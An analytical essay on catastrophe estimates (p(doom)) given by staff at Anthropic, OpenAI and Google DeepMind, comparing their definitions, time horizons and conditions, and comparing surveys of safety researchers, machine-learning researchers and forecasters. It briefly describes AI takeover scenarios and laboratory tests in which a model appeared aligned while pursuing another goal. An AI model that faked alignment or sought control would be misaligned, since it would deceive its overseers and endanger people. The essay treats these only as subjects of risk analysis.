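# Why safety researchers at frontier AI labs put the risk of catastrophe in the tens of percent

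## What a catastrophe estimate says and why the lab figures need explaining

People who work on the safety of advanced AI often state a percentage for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train some of the most capable AI models in the world, public estimates from safety staff and chief executives often fall between about 10 and 50 percent. These estimates are surprisingly high, given that few people would board an aircraft if its maker's own safety engineers put the odds of disaster at one in ten. But people who were sure of disaster would give a number much higher than 10 or 20 percent, people who thought the danger remote would give a much lower one, and few of the lab staff who give a number take either position.

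These numbers reached the wider public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compared this to Boeing's head of safety announcing similar odds for the next generation of aircraft just before takeoff. Actual US regulations require that any failure that would bring down an airliner be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines as a failure nobody expects to happen in the whole operating life of every aircraft of the type.

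One weakness of the comparison is that the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on more than a century of safety data, while AI has never caused an extinction and so offers no base rate, as Shendruk (2026) points out in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Shendruk considers the percentages hunches that deserve no trust. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, partly agrees. He puts the number at 10 to 20 percent but also calls any such number a "wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

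They are right that nobody calculates these figures from data. But guesses can fall anywhere, and elsewhere they vary widely. In the same Axios article, the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99.99 percent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun rates doom as much less likely than nuclear holocaust. So we still need to explain why people inside the labs so often guess in the tens of percent.

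### What the number is

A catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Most people in the field call it p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a subjective probability with no standard method behind it, so it measures how strongly a person believes a catastrophe will happen. Someone who says 10 percent considers the catastrophe about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten balls.

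People use "doom" to mean several different events. Extinction is the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, including losing control of the future for good. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. In these discussions, takeover usually results from a failure to align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend.

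*Stop talking about p(doom)*, a forum essay, recommends dropping the term because two people can trade numbers at length without noticing that they are answering different questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows that a single extinction probability can be informative if its time horizon, endpoint and assumptions are clear. Anyone comparing two estimates needs to know which event and time horizon each one covers, what it is conditional on, and how much the speaker has deferred to other people.

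### Pinning an estimate down

Readers can easily mistake which event an estimate refers to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which covers much more than human extinction. Shendruk nonetheless defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Amodei at 10 to 25 percent. Surveys can also combine different events. The best-known question put to AI researchers, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asks about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Yet when *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked forum readers what they counted as doom, about 80 percent of the 21 who answered left disempowerment out. Someone who defines doom that way could give 15 percent on the survey and 5 percent when asked about doom in conversation,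 without having changed their mind.

The time horizon also gets lost easily. Coxon wrote of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade, meaning about 2030. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly, but a few lines later gives his figure as the chance of destruction by 2030.

A comparison of two estimates shows how much this can distort. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, as Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three. A steady 4 percent a year would come to about 11.5 percent over three years (1 − 0.96³), so his figures imply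 that the second and third years are more dangerous than the first. Hubinger's minimum of 10 percent, spread evenly over ten years, comes to about 1 percent a year. Christiano's 4 percent is the smaller headline number, but roughly four times Hubinger's minimum as a yearly rate. Part of that gap comes from the difference in the events being estimated, since people can lose control of AI without going extinct.

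Then there is the condition. Some estimates describe what will happen, full stop. Others describe what will happen *if* something else happens first, typically if someone builds superintelligence. The two are linked by a standard rule, where S stands for "superintelligence arrives within the period":

P(catastrophe) = P(S) × P(catastrophe if S) + P(not S) × P(catastrophe if not S)

Someone might think that superintelligence has a 30 percent chance of arriving within ten years, that it would bring catastrophe 60 percent of the time, and that the risk without it is 2 percent. Their overall estimate is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 19 percent, but they would answer 60 percent if asked about the risk given that superintelligence arrives. Similarly, alongside the 15 percent, Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control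 of it permanently. The two claims are consistent because he is very unsure how soon such systems will arrive.

People also disagree about which condition an estimate should assume. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who regards catastrophe as close to certain on the present course, has objected to asking for p(doom). In the discussion under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, readers considered asking instead for the chance of doom if superintelligence arrives soon and developers build it with present techniques. One commenter replied that developers will be using different techniques by then, so the answer could badly overstate the actual risk, and that listeners would keep mistaking the conditional estimate for the overall one. That seems right, and it applies to any conditional estimate repeated outside its original conversation.

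The last item concerns deference. *Independent impression*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as a belief formed without deferring to what other people believe. An all-things-considered estimate also gives some weight to other people's views. Suppose a researcher works through the arguments and arrives at 40 percent, then learns that several colleagues she respects say 5 percent. She might settle on 20. Both are honest answers to "what's your p(doom)?", and hardly anyone says which kind they are giving. The distinction matters more for a group than for one person, because ten people who reach 20 percent separately provide ten pieces of evidence about what the arguments support, but if they reach it by looking at one another, the number may be closer to one or two.

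### One person, several numbers

In 2023, after leaving OpenAI and well before joining its board, Christiano estimated how likely a really bad outcome from AI was by splitting the question into parts. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labor obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's 2023 estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| … by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| … later on, by smarter systems that those AI systems build | 7% |
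| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| … because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| … for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

The rows overlap, so the column can't simply be added up. Christiano's 46 percent consists of 22 percent for takeover, 9 percent for mass death without a takeover, and 15 percent for other ways of ruining the future during a period of very fast change, such as a permanent dystopia. Futures in which most people die account for 20 of those 46 points. In the other 26, more than half of the total, most people are still alive ten years on.

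All of these can reasonably be called p(doom). A writer could accurately quote Christiano at 11 percent to make him sound calm, or at 46 percent to make him sound alarmed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) put him at 10 to 20 percent in a list of well-known people's estimates, one of which was for what the list called a "somewhat related question".

The horizon in the table is also unusual because it runs ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, not from 2023. Converting it to a calendar date requires a separate forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. The figures also depend on the assumed conditions. When a reader asked about a world that makes no effort to avoid takeover, Christiano put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at about 50 percent, up from 15, but said he wasn't sure "no effort" was a coherent thing to imagine.

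He also told readers to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. The difference between his 20 and his 22 is therefore too small to matter. The difference between his 11 and his 46 does matter, because the 11 covers only deaths from a takeover, which are one part of the ruined futures counted in the 46. On any given day, the first number has to be smaller than the second.

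Christiano was once asked whether his numbers allowed for people's efforts to prevent disaster. He said they did, and called them "all-things-considered" estimates. His answer doesn't show how far he had deferred to other people's views. He used the phrase again for the 4 and 15 percent in 2026. From here on, "all-things-considered" always has the narrower meaning given above, an estimate that gives weight to other people's views.

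### The labs, and who speaks from them

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The three that matter here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. According to Fortune (2026), the nonprofit now holds 26 percent of the business, Microsoft holds 27 percent, and employees and other investors own the rest.

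News coverage tends to call everyone at these companies an "AI researcher" or an "AI expert", which hides differences that matter for interpreting their numbers. Safety researchers, such as Hubinger, work on making AI systems safe. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, wrote that thinking about how to stop AI from killing everyone was "literally my day job". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected his post with eight others. Capability staff make the models more powerful. Coxon, whose resignation set off the September alarm, belonged to this group. He did research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. Executives decide what the company builds and releases, raise the money for it and speak in its name.

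Some people fit none of these groups. Christiano oversees OpenAI as a board member and is not an employee. He sits on a committee that, according to the OpenAI Foundation, provides governance over safety and security across OpenAI. Job titles don't always show which group someone belongs to. Zeteo identifies several of the people it quotes only as "technical staff", a label that fits both safety and capability work.

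### Four explanations

There are four main explanations for why lab researchers' estimates so often fall in the tens of percent. More than one may apply to the same person.

- The figures follow the evidence: what people know about AI progress and the difficulty of alignment supports a risk of about this size, and lab staff are close enough to the work to see it.
- The figures follow from how people express deep uncertainty: someone who can neither calculate the chance of an unprecedented event nor rule it out will tend to name a number in this range, whatever the true risk.
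- The figures follow from a selection effect, a pattern in a group that comes from who enters it, stays in it or speaks for it, with no one changing their mind: people who think doom is nearly certain avoid or leave the labs, and people who think it negligible don't go into safety work.
- The figures follow from the position of people who are building the thing they fear, through cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's actions, which people may relieve by changing the beliefs) and motivated reasoning (weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants).

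## What people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said

All four explanations assume that people at the labs put the risk in the tens of percent. Checking this requires looking at what each person said and what question they were answering.

Two collections are useful sources for these statements. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* prints speakers' own words, often with the interviewer's question. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, so its editors have a reason to prefer alarming quotes. For Hinton, they chose a 2024 remark putting the risk above 50 percent, well over the 10 to 20 percent in most news coverage. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* covers estimates up to 2023 and is careful about what each person was estimating, though it mostly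 summarizes instead of quoting. AI Impacts asks readers to treat the figures as glimpses of someone's thinking at one moment.

The other figures come from interviews and news reports. Amodei gave his 2025 answer on stage, and Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) quotes it. His 2023 range is usually paraphrased. Axios calls the event a catastrophic outcome, while CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, described a catastrophe with far-reaching consequences for human civilization, caused by AI systems malfunctioning or people misusing them. Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, gave his figure on a podcast, transcribed in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave his in a video for the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research. The Jerusalem Post ran Reuters' report of it as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

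| Name | Role and employer at the time | Date | Figure | Event | Horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Co-founder, DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction from badly made AI | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Rohin Shah | Research scientist, DeepMind | 2021 | 33–70% | Extinction, if literally no one works on the problem | None given | AI Impacts |
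| Scott Aaronson | Computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, working on safety | 2023 | 2% | The generative AI race plays a central part in human extinction | None given | AI Impacts |
| Jan Leike | Co-lead of the Superalignment team, OpenAI | 2023 | 10–90% | "Doom", undefined | None given | If Anyone Builds It |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | 2023 | 70% | "AI doom", undefined | None given | If Anyone Builds It |
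| Victoria Krakovna | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | 2023 | About 20% | Her own death from AI | Before 2100 | If Anyone Builds It |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe for human civilization | None given | Axios; CryptoRank |
| Benjamin Mann | Co-founder, Anthropic | July 2025 | 0–10% | Existential catastrophe or another "extremely bad outcome" | None given | *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* |
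| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Zeteo |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction | None given | The Jerusalem Post |
| Paul Christiano | Board member, OpenAI's nonprofit | September 2026 | 4%; 15% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | His own statement |

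### Dates, employers and missing names

The employers and dates for these estimates are easy to get wrong. *If Anyone Builds It* identifies Leike by his later job at Anthropic, but he was at OpenAI in 2023, as AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) shows. Kokotajlo, now known as an OpenAI whistleblower, still worked there when he gave his 70 percent estimate. Legg answered three years before Google bought DeepMind, when no program could hold a conversation like ChatGPT can. Some lists date his answer to 2025, apparently because an editor looked it up that year.

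Neither collection has a number from Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan or Jack Clark, from Sam Bowman, one of Anthropic's senior alignment researchers, or from Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI.

Some lists of AI risk estimates put Holden Karnofsky at 10 to 90 percent. That figure comes from a passage he wrote in August 2022, before he joined Anthropic, when he was running the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He imagined a scenario in which very powerful AI arrives soon, and said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10 or above 90 percent. He was describing which views he found overconfident, so it's a stretch to call the range his own estimate.

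Shah's row could also mislead, because 33 to 70 percent makes him look like one of the field's gloomier researchers when he is one of the more hopeful. That range assumes that nobody tries to solve the problem, which nobody expects. In 2019 he gave a 10 percent chance of things going badly if longtermists, people whose main concern is humanity's distant future, did no additional safety research. In 2020, before joining DeepMind, he put the existential risk from AI at 5 percent with no such condition. AI Impacts still listed the 5 percent as his current best guess at the end of 2023. If he held the 5 percent and the 33 to 70 percent at the same time, he must have expected people's efforts to cut the risk by a factor of at least six or seven.

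### Why "over 10 percent" is compatible with 80

Of the twelve entries, five are points (counting Christiano's pair as one entry), five are ranges and two are lower bounds.

The lower bounds are Hubinger's and Nanda's, which are also the two most recent statements from safety researchers employed at the labs. Neither means "about 10 percent", since a researcher who thought extinction was 80 percent likely could honestly say "over 10 percent" or "at least 10 percent". Hubinger's covers only the next decade, so his estimate for all time has to be at least as high and could be much higher.

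Someone with a high estimate has decent reasons to choose a low bound. Nanda called 10 percent "ridiculously high". Anyone trying to convince the public that companies are being reckless needs no larger number, and naming one gives people something else to argue about. Hubinger would also need much stronger arguments to justify exactly 35 percent than to justify "more than 10".

On the other hand, people usually make the strongest claim they believe, and someone at 80 percent will often say "probably". So the phrase is some evidence of a moderate view. How much depends on how often people with different estimates would use it. Suppose a listener starts out thinking that a researcher is equally likely to hold 15 percent or 80 percent. Suppose too that half of the people at 15 would put it as "over 10 percent", and a fifth of the people at 80 would. After hearing the phrase, the listener's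 probability that the researcher is at 15 should be:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 71%

That's a fairly small move from 50 percent, and the inputs are invented. If people at 80 percent used the phrase as often as people at 15 percent, hearing it wouldn't help the listener tell which group the researcher belonged to.

### What the ranges mean

Mann's "somewhere between 0 and 10 percent" is only an upper bound, since the range starts at zero. He gave it when asked for the odds of aligning AI correctly, and qualified it by saying that the question is very hard, the error bars are wide, there are few comparable cases to learn from, and most people are bad at forecasting anything less likely than 10 percent.

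Mann also explained where the number comes from. Anthropic distinguishes three possible worlds: one where aligning AI is close to impossible, one where it happens more or less by default, and one in between where the outcome depends on what developers do. Mann thinks the middle one is most likely. He cited the apparent success of current alignment techniques as evidence against the pessimistic world, and laboratory tests in which a model appeared to be aligned while pursuing some other goal as evidence against the optimistic one. Overall, he thought things were "overwhelmingly likely to go well", but that hardly anyone is working on the risk that they won't.

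Mann puts the risk at 10 percent at most and Nanda at 10 percent at least. Both could therefore hold the same estimate of 10 percent, although Mann sounds optimistic about it and Nanda sounds horrified.

Leike's range is at the other extreme because it excludes almost nothing. The interviewer gave it first, saying that his own p(doom) was probably more than 10 and less than 90 percent, and that he hadn't spent much time pinning it down. Leike replied that he would probably give the same range. He might have agreed to a different range too, so readers shouldn't put much weight on the endpoints.

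The width of Leike's range makes more sense given that his plan for alignment relied on a series of untried steps. In a 2023 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he said that he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans and didn't think anyone else did. He planned to start with the easier problem of aligning the next generation of models, then have those models help align their successors, and so on up to superintelligence. He thought that experiments could settle many of the open questions, such as whether a model that gets imperfect feedback learns to be honest or learns to lie when it can get away with it.

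Legg said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate, and his own two numbers differ by a factor of ten. He was also asked about human suffering. He thought prolonged suffering was quite unlikely, because a superintelligence that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently.

The midpoint of a range is a fair summary only if the speaker leans toward neither end, and none of the four people who gave ranges said this was the case. The midpoints are 50 percent for Leike, 27.5 for Legg, 17.5 for Amodei in 2023 and 5 for Mann. They average 25 percent, the same as Amodei's 2025 figure, but this is not evidence of agreement because none of the four gave those midpoints as estimates. The choice of midpoint is also arbitrary. Legg's endpoints, 5 and 50 percent, differ by a factor of ten, and their geometric mean, about 16 percent, is as reasonable a midpoint as 27.5.

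### Separating the events

Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* places published figures on a single scale from 0 to 100 percent, with a caution against comparing them directly. The caution matters because the figures refer to different events, as sorting the table by event shows.

Five of the twelve entries, those from Legg, Shah, Aaronson, Hubinger and Nanda, concern extinction. Shah's depends on a condition that is already false. Aaronson's 2 percent is the only point estimate among the other four, and it covers an unusually narrow event. He was asking whether the generative AI race that began around 2016 or 2017 would play a central causal role in human extinction, so some other kind of AI that wiped people out a century later might not count. Legg gave a range of 5 to 50 percent. Hubinger and Nanda gave only lower bounds, so the four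 estimates start at 2 percent and have no stated maximum.

Krakovna's 20 percent was her answer to an interviewer who asked how likely she was to die from AI before 2100, though it is often listed as a p(doom). She could die in an AI-assisted pandemic that most people survive. A 40 percent chance of a disaster that kills half of humanity, for example, would by itself give her a 20 percent chance of dying. Extinction would certainly kill her if she were still alive, so her answer puts a rough ceiling of 20 percent on how likely she thought extinction was in her lifetime. No other safety researcher's figure in the table sets a ceiling that low, but she gave hers off the top of her head.

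Four entries concern a broader catastrophe, and they don't agree well either. Mann and Amodei co-founded the same company and spoke two months apart. Mann gave at most 10 percent to an extremely bad outcome, while Amodei gave 25 percent to things going really, really badly, which sounds like much the same event. Amodei gave the other 75 percent to things going "really, really well", which leaves no room for a merely disappointing future. He had just said he hated the term p(doom), and his figures seem to be a rough split between good and bad more than a forecast of any defined event. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted the bad outcome as "a society-ending disaster", which is stronger than anything in the quoted answer. Christiano's 4 and 15 percent are the easiest figures in the table to use because they come with a clear event and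 clear dates, but they stop after three years.

The remaining two figures are for an undefined "doom": Leike's 10 to 90 percent and Kokotajlo's 70 percent. Kokotajlo added that people with estimates below about 20 percent were being very unreasonable. Aaronson, who was at OpenAI in the same year, gave a figure of 2 percent. Kokotajlo and Aaronson may have meant different events, but definitions alone can't easily explain a 35-fold difference.

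Only three of the twelve entries, one from Krakovna and two from Amodei, fall entirely between 10 and 50 percent. None of the three is an estimate of the risk of extinction.

### People who don't give a number

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed the risk of AI ending the world for more than a decade without putting a percentage on it. The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication on the AI industry, collected his statements up to 2024. In February 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A few months later, he said that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. "Most likely" literally means more than 50 percent, but he was at least partly joking. In November 2023, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go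 extinct. In October 2025, he said on the podcast *MD Meets* that the risk was big enough to take seriously.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a similar answer on the *Hard Fork* podcast in February 2024. He treated the risk as greater than zero and worth researching very carefully. Both men's answers are consistent with a risk of 1 percent or 40 percent, while Hubinger and Nanda at least rule out the low end.

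Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, replied to Hubinger in September 2026 that he didn't know his probabilities for literal extinction. Zeteo quoted him as adding that at the current pace humanity would be "quite lucky" to find and stay on the narrow path between the bad outcomes. People don't usually call an outcome lucky when they expect it, so Wolfe may well think that some kind of bad outcome is more likely than not. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment research engineer at OpenAI, said in one of the Palisade videos that it was "anybody's guess" whether people would cure cancer, lose every job or all die. Leaving people like these out of a table of estimates doesn't make the table more representative, and it isn't obvious whether the omission makes the estimates too high or too low overall.

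Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, has a different reason for avoiding a single figure. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025, he said he was optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe. So he separates the danger if people carry on as they are from the danger after they react to it, and only the first worries him.

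*If Anyone Builds It* is far more pessimistic than Pichai, but it objects to single probabilities for a related reason. Someone might give a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent catastrophe, or because they think it could but won't. The book warns that listeners who mistake the second view for the first may give up on a disaster they could have stopped. Apart from Shah and Christiano, hardly anyone in the table made clear how much they assumed the rest of the world would respond.

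## Whether the figures cluster and whether the labs differ from other groups

The twelve entries in the table come from people who were willing to give a number in public and whose number a journalist or editor thought worth repeating, so we can't tell from them what a typical safety researcher at a lab thinks. Surveys are better for this because they also reach people who never talk to reporters, although they still miss those who don't reply.

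### Safety researchers in 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger sent a two-question survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed the survey on to their colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Forty-four people, about 38 percent, replied.

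Both questions asked how likely the future was to turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been, but they gave different causes. One blamed humanity for doing too little technical safety research. The median answer to that was 20 percent and the mean about 30. The other blamed AI systems for not doing what the people deploying them wanted, which is roughly a failure of alignment. Those answers were higher, and Bensinger broke them down by employer:

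| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who named an employer other than MIRI (22 people, including OpenAI's) | 28% | 26% |
| No employer named (17 people) | 45% | 35% |
| All 44 | 40% | 30% |

Of the three labs, the survey covers only OpenAI, and the OpenAI row is based on very few people. Nineteen of the 44 respondents were technical safety or strategy researchers at MIRI, OpenAI or the two university groups. Five of the 44 worked at MIRI and at least five of the 19 at the universities, so about nine at most worked at OpenAI. Nobody marked DeepMind as their employer, though some of the 17 who left the question blank may have worked there. Anthropic, which started that year, wasn't on the list.

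Even so, lab staff and people doing similar work elsewhere answered the same question in the survey, and the OpenAI group doesn't look more worried than the rest. Its median matches that of the 22 respondents who named an employer other than MIRI, and its mean is lower. The medians match partly because those 22 include OpenAI's staff. MIRI is the group that stands out, since without its five respondents the mean for the whole survey would fall from 40 percent to about 35.

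Individual answers varied widely around the medians. One person put the risk from AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted at 2 percent, and another put it at 96. Bensinger, who knew the field well, had expected more agreement. He had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at these organizations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10 percent. On the closest survey question, which was about too little research, only 11 of the 19 gave an answer above 10 percent.

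Some of the variation came from the wording. One respondent's answer of 50 percent included futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, and was more like 15 percent on a narrower reading. People also disagreed about what "drastically less" means. Bensinger would count losing a tenth of the future's value as an existential catastrophe, while others reserve the term for losing most of it. Bensinger later said that he would probably put a number in the question if he ran the survey again.

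### Why a similar survey found a lower median

Nine months earlier, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance. They invited 135 people, and 75 replied. The mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23 percent, and the median was 10 percent. For the next 50 years, the mean was 12 percent and the median was 5 percent.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's median was a third of Bensinger's, even though they asked about a broader event. They counted any existential catastrophe that wouldn't have happened without AI, including one where people misuse it or fight a war with it. Bensinger asked about AI systems not doing what people wanted, which leaves out most catastrophes caused by misuse or war.

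MIRI accounts for some of the gap. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked there, compared with one of 43 in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's. But the median among Bensinger's other respondents who named an employer was still 26 percent. The two surveys were also sent to different organizations. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett didn't contact OpenAI or DeepMind, and they included several smaller groups and think tanks for which advanced AI was only one topic among many.

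The answer format probably affected the results too. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett gave people a list of percentages to choose from, starting at 0.0001 percent, with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90. People might have concluded from the list that a small number was the normal answer. Bensinger let people write any number, but his respondents knew that he thought the risk was high, and some had followed the online argument that led him to run the survey. Both effects would widen the gap between the two surveys. Some people may also have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean "extinction", despite the definition, while a future that falls far short of its potential sounds like it could easily happen.

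Two surveys aren't enough to separate these effects. But the means, 23 percent and 28 percent without MIRI and the people who named no employer, are much closer than the medians. I would be wary of any argument that depends on whether the typical safety researcher in 2020 or 2021 put the risk at 10 percent or 25 percent.

The same respondents agreed even less about how a catastrophe would happen. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked them to suppose that one had occurred and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a catch-all for anything else. The scenarios included a single hostile superintelligence, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse. The median for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 percent, but respondents did not agree that the scenarios were about equally likely. Every scenario had at least one person who gave it 70 percent or more, and nearly everyone gave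 at least one scenario 10 percent or less. Respondents also rated their confidence in these answers from 0, for picking at random, to 6, for the certainty people have about fair dice. The median rating was 2.

### Safety leaders in 2026

A more recent survey covers people about to attend the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. In February 2026, they estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent.

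The middle half of the answers, from 14 to 50 percent, is close to the 10 to 50 percent that people associate with the labs. It's a loose cluster, though, since the other half were at or beyond the ends of that range. The answers bunch toward the low end, with half of them between 5 and 25 percent, while nine people gave 70 percent or more. Some of the spread again comes from respondents estimating different events. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad.

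One critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas, had given them memos arguing for some of those ideas, and had then reported the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30 percent of the thinking on AI safety. Another commenter listed groups he considered distinct from the one at the summit, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers and people at Anthropic. An organizer replied that a meeting about existential risk will attract people who worry about it, but many attendees had probably answered before they saw the memos or the full agenda.

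The critic is right that 25 percent shouldn't count as an expert verdict on AI, because people who think the risk is tiny rarely become leaders in preventing it. But a like-minded group is useful for comparison with the labs. If people who share the safety community's outlook give numbers like these whether or not a lab pays them, their outlook explains the numbers better than their pay does.

### Machine-learning researchers and forecasters

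Most people who study AI don't work on safety, and two large projects show how their estimates compare with those of people who do. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the results and also summarize the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

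| Group | Year | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders at the summit | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Safety and governance researchers (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett) | 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
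| General existential-risk experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The tournament figures are lower partly because they leave out disempowerment. But that omission can't explain differences within the tournament, where everyone answered the same question and the existential-risk experts' median was still more than twelve times the superforecasters'. There were only 15 of those experts, and the uncertainty interval around their median runs from 1.9 to 14 percent. Even so, the bottom of that interval is well above 0.75 percent, the top of the superforecasters' interval.

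The machine-learning researchers are closer to the safety community than their median suggests. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them put at least a 10 percent chance on extinction or something comparably bad. So an estimate of "over 10 percent", like Hubinger's, doesn't set a lab researcher far apart from the field. The groups differ more in how many people give estimates well above 10 percent. The mean estimate across all the machine-learning researchers was only 9 percent for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming that machines eventually outperform people at every task.

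These answers could be too high if worried researchers were more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, argues that this doesn't explain the result. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 percent of the people who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same median of 5 percent as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that a few very worried respondents pulled up the median, but it doesn't show that 5 percent is a well-informed estimate, since people who had barely considered the subject gave it too.

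AI Impacts also found medians of at least 5 percent among researchers in both industry and academia. That is some evidence against a large effect of working for a company, but "industry" covers far more employers than three frontier labs, and most of these researchers don't work on safety. Some of the gap between 5 and 25 percent could also come from when the surveys were done. The AI Impacts median for extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but AI has advanced a great deal since, and the summit survey is more than two years newer. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but still hadn't published the results in October 2025.

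### When researchers choose their own worries

By contrast, when a University College London team used an open question to ask more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation reports the result in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

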